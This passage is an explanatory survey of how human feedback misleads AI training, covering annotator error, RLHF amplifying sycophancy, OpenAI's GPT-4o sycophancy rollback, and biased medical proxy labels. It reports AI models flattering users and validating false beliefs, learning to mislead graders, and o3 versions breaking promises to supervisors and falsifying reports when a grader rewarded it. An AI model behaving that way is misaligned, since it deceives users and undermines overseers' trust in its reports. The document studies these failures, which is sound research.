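Counting majorities would work in this example, since A beats both of the others, but only because there are no defaults. If annotators may have defaults, then for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults makes the formula fit their choices perfectly. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function fits a person's behaviour under some planner. An engineer who tries to estimate all three from choices alone could therefore end up with any ranking, whatever statistical method they use.

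Low attention is expensive even when the engineer knows exactly how low it is. Suppose there is no default, and the engineer wants to know whether A is better than B by δ or worse by δ. To keep the chance of a wrong answer to at most α, the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4 × (1 − 2α)² ÷ (β² × δ²)

For a gap of 2, keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least 81 labels when attention is 0.1 and at least 8,100 when it is 0.01. No number of labels is enough when attention is zero. Helping annotators see the difference, for example by giving them more time or a pharmacist to consult, may therefore be cheaper than collecting more labels from people who can't see it.

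### What votes and response times reveal

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Xing split the log odds into a part that a single score for each model could explain and a cyclic part that no scores could explain, like the mismatch between 2.4 and 0.4 above. The cyclic share was 4.2%. In simulations where single scores were correct and only chance caused mismatches, the share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

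Limited attention is only one possible explanation. Xing points out that pooling different voters and prompts could produce the same pattern, and that the platform chose which models to pair. The evidence was also weaker (p = 0.06) when a tie counted as half a win for each model. The misfit is small and probably matters little for ranking chatbots. But a small cyclic share doesn't show that votes measure quality, because if voters gave each model a consistent bonus for its confident tone, the bonus would raise the model's score without creating cycles.

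Xing looked for direct evidence about attention in an experiment where the right answers were known. Its 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much closer. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

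An extra second spent looking at one bar was also associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in accuracy. This could reflect a default, but people may also look longer at whatever they are about to choose.

Response times would be easy to record, so these results are encouraging. Still, 0.035 bits is not much, and judging angles is very different from judging advice. People also needed no expert knowledge to notice the differences in the experiment. An annotator who misses the bleeding risk might hesitate between two answers that look alike, or might choose one quickly and confidently because it sounds better. A fast response shows that some difference seemed clear to the annotator, but it may not be the difference that mattered.

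### What annotators believe about the system

Even an attentive annotator may answer a different question from the one the engineer had in mind. Suppose one clip shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car always drives perfectly, because it is quicker, but the inland road is better if the car sometimes drifts. The annotator's choice therefore depends on how reliably they think the car drives, even though both clips show it arriving safely.

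Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether annotators' beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their real choices. They showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which the car always drove legally but was faster in one clip and more cautious in the other. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

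The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only 46 people in each group, out of 259 in total, and counted only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can change comparisons, but not that they usually change them a lot.

These changes are reasonable, since someone who has just watched a car crash has good reason to want it to slow down. But the reward model is trained only on which clip the annotator chose, so it will treat a doubt about the car's competence as a general preference for slow driving. If the car later improves, the reward model will still favour slow driving. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training.

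### The annotator's condition

Judgments can also change during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses labels from 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 pictures in a row. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, but one worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts. In later batches, two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. Neither study involved comparing chatbots' answers, but that is probably at least as tiring.

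Tired annotators who choose at random mostly make the data noisier. A shared mood could do more damage, because it could bias many annotators' choices in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress, perhaps after weeks of reading about abuse or suicide, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They propose a way to study this hypothesis but have no data from annotators.

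Averaging over more labels would not remove an effect of annotators' stress. Suppose that 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, and that stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. An even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of that answer, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With ten times as many labels from the same workforce, the estimated gap would be more precise but still about 0.12.

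The proposed audit would give chatbots 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure how early and how strongly each answer validates the user's feelings. If stressed annotators had shaped the reward, heavy validation should appear mainly in answers about distressing subjects. But a company might also deliberately design a chatbot to behave that way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that showing the cause would require records of annotators' work or a controlled experiment.

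### Pooling people who disagree

Often there is no single right answer for annotators to miss, unlike in the cases discussed so far. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as fatigue or the annotator's identity.

They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from its users' comparisons. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 20% of users qualify and value this information at 10, while the other 80% find it a slight nuisance and value it at −1. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But answers that mention it win only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave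 it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to come up, the usual method ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This explains why B came first in Xing's example. Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much they care. The same researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

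The average isn't obviously the right target either. It gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. The main problem is that engineers who fit a single reward model are choosing a voting rule, usually without meaning to. Like many voting rules, this one can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

An experiment with language models shows how pooling annotators' judgments can cause harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, but was useless for judging helpfulness. One trained only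 on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both sets of labels did so 25.1% of the time.

They then trained a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer, instead of one number. Answers that were helpful but harmful got a wide range, because the labels conflicted. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method detects when people disagree or criteria conflict, but engineers still have to decide how to respond. Using the low end is sensible for jailbreaks, but it would not help the students who need the grant.

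Response times could restore some of the missing information about how much people care. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that a person chooses once the evidence accumulating in their mind reaches a threshold, and that it accumulates faster when the preference is stronger. Students who need the grant would then choose faster than those who merely find it a nuisance. Under this assumption, Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice.

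The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, meaning that all are equally cautious. Real people also read at different speeds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those of a single annotator. In simulations, its method matched the usual one with 61–83% of the data. Neither study used response times from people comparing chatbots' answers, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

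### How much annotators agree

Agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed more about law than about the arts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

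A reward model can be more accurate than 71.4%, which the study of research reports treats as a practical upper limit. If 83% of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

Annotators can disagree because their tastes differ rather than because they make errors. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that readers agreed barely more often than chance about which of two stories was better. The evidence suggested that they weighed the same qualities differently, with some caring more about clarity and others about emotional immediacy. Giving such readers more training would not make them agree, and a reward model fitted to all their choices might not match any one reader's preferences.

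But people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators does not come from lasting differences in taste.

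Ghafouri and colleagues found more striking cases in datasets of scores from 0 to 100, including an annotator who gave the same reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. They doubt that there was any preference to measure. They also found that less consistent annotators scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm on average. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistency does not simply average out. However, consistent annotators can still be wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether removing the less consistent ones would produce a better reward model.

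In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. This shows that annotators' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did. It is weaker evidence that the choices themselves are unreliable, because people made them before the swap, while they could see both answers.

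### The case for comparisons

Asking annotators for scores instead would often be worse. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters gave the same set of outputs average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and their agreement was close to zero. A comparison avoids this problem because a generous rater is generous to both answers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators making aesthetic judgments agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them. But a comparison leaves out how much each option matters. In the Pell Grant example, an honest score would show how much the grant matters to the students who need it.

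Averaging also works well against some kinds of error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the usual method ranks answers by average utility if the noise in each answer's evaluation is independent and drawn from the same distribution. Occasional misreadings and misclicks fit this description fairly well, but a shared preference for long answers does not, nor does a mistake in an answer that most annotators miss.

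Wu's tests on reward models support both points. Reversing a random 10% of the training labels reduced one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But when Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the model was least certain, the model learned almost nothing useful. Real errors are probably more like those in the second test, because people are least reliable when they have only a slight preference.

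Because of this unreliability, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. This makes the test more dependable, but annotators also report a slight preference or none when they can't see an important difference, so the filter can discard the comparisons that most needed a closer look.

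## What happens when a system is trained to win approval?

Suppose annotators choose between an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it, and they prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. A reward model that has learned this slight bias accurately predicts how often annotators choose each answer. But a chatbot trained to score well on that reward model may end up agreeing with mistaken users more than 90% of the time, because agreement always earns a little more reward and training keeps reinforcing it.

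This behaviour is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user instead of giving accurate answers or sound advice. A sycophantic chatbot might confirm a wrong calculation, or assure someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. Sycophancy often gets worse after training on human preferences, although engineers use that training to make models behave better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this should happen.

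### How training magnifies a small bias

Engineers usually start from a base model that already writes sensible answers and train it to earn more reward without changing its behavior too much. Let s be the strength of this training, meaning how much reward counts compared with staying close to the base model. (Shapira and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β that measures how closely people's choices follow utility.) In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(s × r), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

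Now take a question from a user with a mistaken belief, and let A be 1 for answers that endorse the belief and 0 for answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in how often the model agrees = Cov(A, exp(s × r)) ÷ (average of exp(s × r))

The covariance and the average are both taken over the answers the base model would give. Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when exp(s × r) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections.

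Suppose the base model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, corrections have a reward of 0, and agreeing answers have a reward of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to annotators choosing agreement 55% of the time. With s = 5, exp(s × r) is 2.72 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The average is 1.34 and the covariance is 0.27, so agreement rises by about 0.20, from 20% to 40%. The table shows what happens at other strengths, and with a base model that hardly ever agreed in the first place:

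| Training strength (s) | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 93% | 36% |

The annotators' bias is the same in every row. A base model that gives factual answers whatever the user thinks has some protection against this bias, because this kind of training can make an answer more common only if the model already gives it sometimes, but strong training wears that protection away.

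When training is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of averages. For small s, exp(s × r) is close to 1 + s × r, and the formula becomes

change in agreement ≈ s × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is how often the base model agrees. Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the gap in average reward decides the direction.

With stronger training, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average reward. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while corrections get 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time, perhaps because that correction is unusually tactful. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so very weak training makes it slightly more common. But training with s = 1 strongly favours the tactful corrections, and agreement falls from 20% to about 4%. If a few agreeing answers got very high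 rewards instead, agreement would become more common.

Engineers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the base model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on how the answers rank, so even a tiny advantage can determine which one is kept. A model that agrees 20% of the time has a 97% chance of agreeing at least once in 16 answers. If every agreeing answer scored slightly higher than every correction, the method would therefore pick an agreeing answer 97% of the time. In practice, the rewards for agreeing answers and corrections overlap, which makes the effect weaker.

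### From annotators' choices to a penalty

If the Bradley–Terry model fits annotators' choices, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are so grovelling that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons, but their average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training would make agreement rarer.

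The bias favours whatever each user seems to believe, so collecting data from people on both sides of a debate does not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, as chatbot users do when they press a thumbs-up button. This is a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues have not tested.

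Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = (1 ÷ s) × log(average of exp(s × r) for agreeing answers ÷ average of exp(s × r) for corrections)

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example with s = 5, the penalty is (1 ÷ 5) × log 2.72, or 0.2, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. The trained model then agrees 20% of the time, just as the base model did. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep most of the benefits of training, but the penalty does not reduce the sycophancy the base model already had.

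The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with a user's false belief. Users often only hint at what they think, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues did test the diagnosis, using factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and thinks that it can. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, which the researchers scored with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers applied best-of-N to another model's answers, agreement became more common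 on those questions as N grew and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

The reward models gave higher scores to correction on most questions, so training for approval does not always produce sycophancy. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the model had different instructions when it wrote the two sets of answers, and the reward models may have scored an encouraging style more highly rather than agreement itself. The reward models were also small, and the ones that companies use may behave differently.

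### Advice that people like

It is much harder to check whether someone was right to stop speaking to their sister than whether muscle turns into fat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice on personal questions like the first in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what users had done or were planning to do 49% more often than people did, on average. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, and the models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

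They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and registered their plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed the person they were playing. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement, compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale:

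| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing replies more and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. People trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI, but it did not influence them noticeably less.

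In all three experiments, training a chatbot on these quality ratings would have rewarded the replies that left people less willing to make up. But the experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much endorsement made people more stubborn and how much criticism made them reconsider. (Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.) All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments measured what people intended to do soon afterwards, not whether they ever made up.

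### What users think afterwards

People's opinion of advice can change once they have acted on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such changes in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They focused on conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

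Researchers had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind every day. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

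Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs. For example, Claude told users that everyday coincidences proved they were under surveillance. Most users in these conversations actively asked Claude whether they were wrong, what to say to a partner, or what to do next, and then usually accepted the answer. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but will not be enough.

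To gauge users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then told Claude that the words had not felt like theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition.

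The exception was users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes to have acted on it, who still gave above-average ratings. This makes sense, because someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them may well be grateful to a chatbot that seemed to help them find out.

The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers often recognised these cases because the user had expressed regret, and someone who has just done that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result shows that some people come to dislike advice they had asked for, but not how many. The figures exclude people who acted on the advice and never mentioned it again, whether or not they were happy with it. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

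Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-N, selecting the answer the preference model scored highest out of N. As N grew, the share of disempowering answers changed little. The preference model was therefore better than raw thumbs-up ratings, which would probably have favoured such answers, but it did not discourage them. The program that classified the answers was unreliable, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

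### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose the primary signal gives agreeing with a user 0.3 less reward than correcting them, and users' ratings give it 0.5 more. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight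 and ratings have 10%, agreeing earns 0.22 less overall, so training discourages it. If the two have equal weight, agreeing earns 0.1 more, so training encourages it.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

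In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seemed to like the model.

The episode is only suggestive evidence about thumbs-up data, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The failure of the user trial is more instructive. Both the trial and the new training signal measured much the same thing, whether people liked the answers, so the trial could hardly reveal that liking was the problem. Social media companies face a similar difficulty when they rank posts by engagement and then judge the ranking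 by engagement. OpenAI did get some warning from human judgment, but it came from testers who had spent time with the model and knew how the company wanted it to behave.

### Learning to please the grader

A system can win approval by making wrong answers look right, without flattering anyone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF raised people's approval of models' answers by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points while barely making the answers more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the experiments, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they corrected one of these bugs, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

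A more general worry is that models may learn to pursue approval itself, whatever earns it. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves exactly like one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. Their grader was a program that scores code, not a person.

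Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a model might have inferred that the leaders wanted whatever the grader rewarded, and a model loyal to the leaders would have looked like one chasing reward.

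Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It was also much larger for the late version in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports. The pattern extended to trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions on average more strongly favored the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and small or doubtful on others. When the documents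 involved a conflict between two of those other authorities instead, the results changed much less during training.

Worryingly, these results suggest that a model's honesty can depend on what it has learned about its grader. The late version kept its promise most of the time when honesty was rewarded, so it would have looked trustworthy in a test under those conditions. But the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked, and the study used false documents to create conflicts that might be rare in practice. The study also doesn't show that human ratings have the same effect as an automated code grader. They could, because the reward in RLHF comes from a reward model, which is also an automated grader.

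### Might people reasonably want encouragement?

Someone who has just lost a job may need reassurance more than a list of their mistakes, and someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may simply be short of time. High ratings for agreeable answers could therefore measure benefit accurately, and researchers who call those answers harmful could be imposing their own standards. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings they found could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and that deferring to someone else, as patients do to doctors, is not always a loss.

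Ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return are not enough to answer this objection, because they would be high whether or not the encouragement was good for people. The label of disempowerment potential is not enough either, because it identifies a risk but not whether the user would mind taking it. OpenAI withdrew its update, but its account includes no measure of whether users were worse off.

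Cheng and colleagues varied how warm a chatbot's reply was separately from whether it endorsed the user's behaviour. Warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but endorsement had a large effect on both. A chatbot can therefore comfort people without telling them they were right, so wanting it to be kind is a weak reason to train it to agree.

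The fall in willingness to repair relationships also matters because it affects someone who gains nothing from the user's pleasant conversation, such as a friend who never gets an apology. But this counts as harm only if the user owed an apology. A community of Reddit users had judged that for the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right.

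For factual questions, the objection is usually weak. A person who asks whether muscle turns into fat presumably wants the correct answer rather than a comforting mistake. An exception is one of Shapira and colleagues' test questions, in which a user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. Agreeing would do no harm.

Regret is the most direct answer to the objection, because it is the user's own judgment after seeing the consequences. When people wish they had not sent a message that they once rated highly, we can say the first rating was misleading without imposing an outside standard. But regret is too late to help the person who sent the message, and people who remain happy with a false belief never feel it. The only way to find their error is to check the belief against the facts.

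## Do experts' labels record what the experts know?

Many AI systems learn from experts' recorded judgments, but a label records only what an expert concluded about one case on one occasion. In an example from Kleinberg et al., a program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what they will write, but a hospital wants their expert opinion. That is roughly what they would say if they were rested, looked carefully and used everything they know.

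A radiologist's written diagnosis can fall short of what she knows because she had a bad afternoon. It can also be wrong when she follows her training fully, because the training was incomplete. Developers seldom have anything more reliable to compare the diagnosis with. Even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's judgment about what the cells look like.

### Tired eyes and imagined streaks

Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An increase of that size would raise a 4% error rate to 5%. Random slips would mostly add noise to the data. Fatigue would do more harm if it made radiologists miss faint fractures, because a program trained on their labels would learn that these are normal.

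An expert's label can also depend on the case that came before it. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a run of one result the other is due, such as expecting tails because a coin has just landed heads four times. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for it among American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, although the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, comparing pitches in the same place, and the effect was larger near the edge of the strike zone. Chen and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that an average case looks weaker after a strong one.

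Kleinberg et al. suggest that a radiologist who has just seen several normal X-rays may likewise feel that an abnormal one is due. This is plausible, but the 2016 study included no radiologists. A program that processes each X-ray without the ones before it could not learn this habit, which would only appear as noise in the labels. A system trained on a judge's decisions in sequence could learn it.

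Labels also depend on what the expert was looking for. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it while searching for nodules. If a report mentions only nodules, that is weak evidence that nothing else was there.

Baseball makes a shared error easy to see, because the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, while umpires call an irregular oval that is wider and shorter. Kleinberg et al. imagine a robot umpire trained on those calls, which would learn the oval. With more calls from more umpires, it would only learn the oval more precisely. One could argue that the oval is the real strike zone, since players have learned to expect it. Whoever builds the robot has to decide whether it should follow the rule or the practice, and can't settle that from the calls.

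### Learning from patients' pain

Medicine rarely has a rule book that would expose an error doctors share, but patients' reports sometimes can. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, using a 0-to-4 scale from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade misses.

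Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a neural network to look at an X-ray and predict how much pain the patient reported in that knee, instead of the grade a doctor had given it. They used 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients for training and tested the network on 1,295 other people. Then they worked out how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could account for:

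share explained = 1 − (gap between patients with the same severity ÷ overall gap)

Doctors' grades explained 9% of the gap in reported pain between Black patients and other patients (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the network's predictions explained 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain overall, the gap would be 9.1 points among people with the same grade and 5.7 points among people with the same predicted pain. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education.

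Even a well-rested radiologist who applied the severity scale perfectly would have recorded a grade that left out some causes of the patient's pain. This omission can affect treatment, because doctors use severity when they decide who should have a knee replacement.

The network explained only about 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained. The study also didn't identify which features of the knee the doctors were missing. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural networks can identify a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, so a network trained on pain could in principle narrow the gap by recognising race, without finding anything wrong with the knee. The grade may also still be more useful to a surgeon who wants to know how far the bone has worn away rather than how much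 the knee hurts.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

Pierson and colleagues could replace the label because patients had reported their pain. Often nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, so developers use a recorded substitute, called a proxy label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a proxy label that had serious consequences.

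American hospitals used a commercial program to identify the patients who most needed extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more to treat. It did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's scores with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients who scored just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because Black patients found it harder to get care. Because the program predicted spending accurately, it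 underestimated Black patients' needs relative to white patients', and a developer who checked only the cost predictions would have missed this bias.

The researchers then trained new versions of the program on the same kind of records and changed only the label:

| What the program predicted | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
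| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

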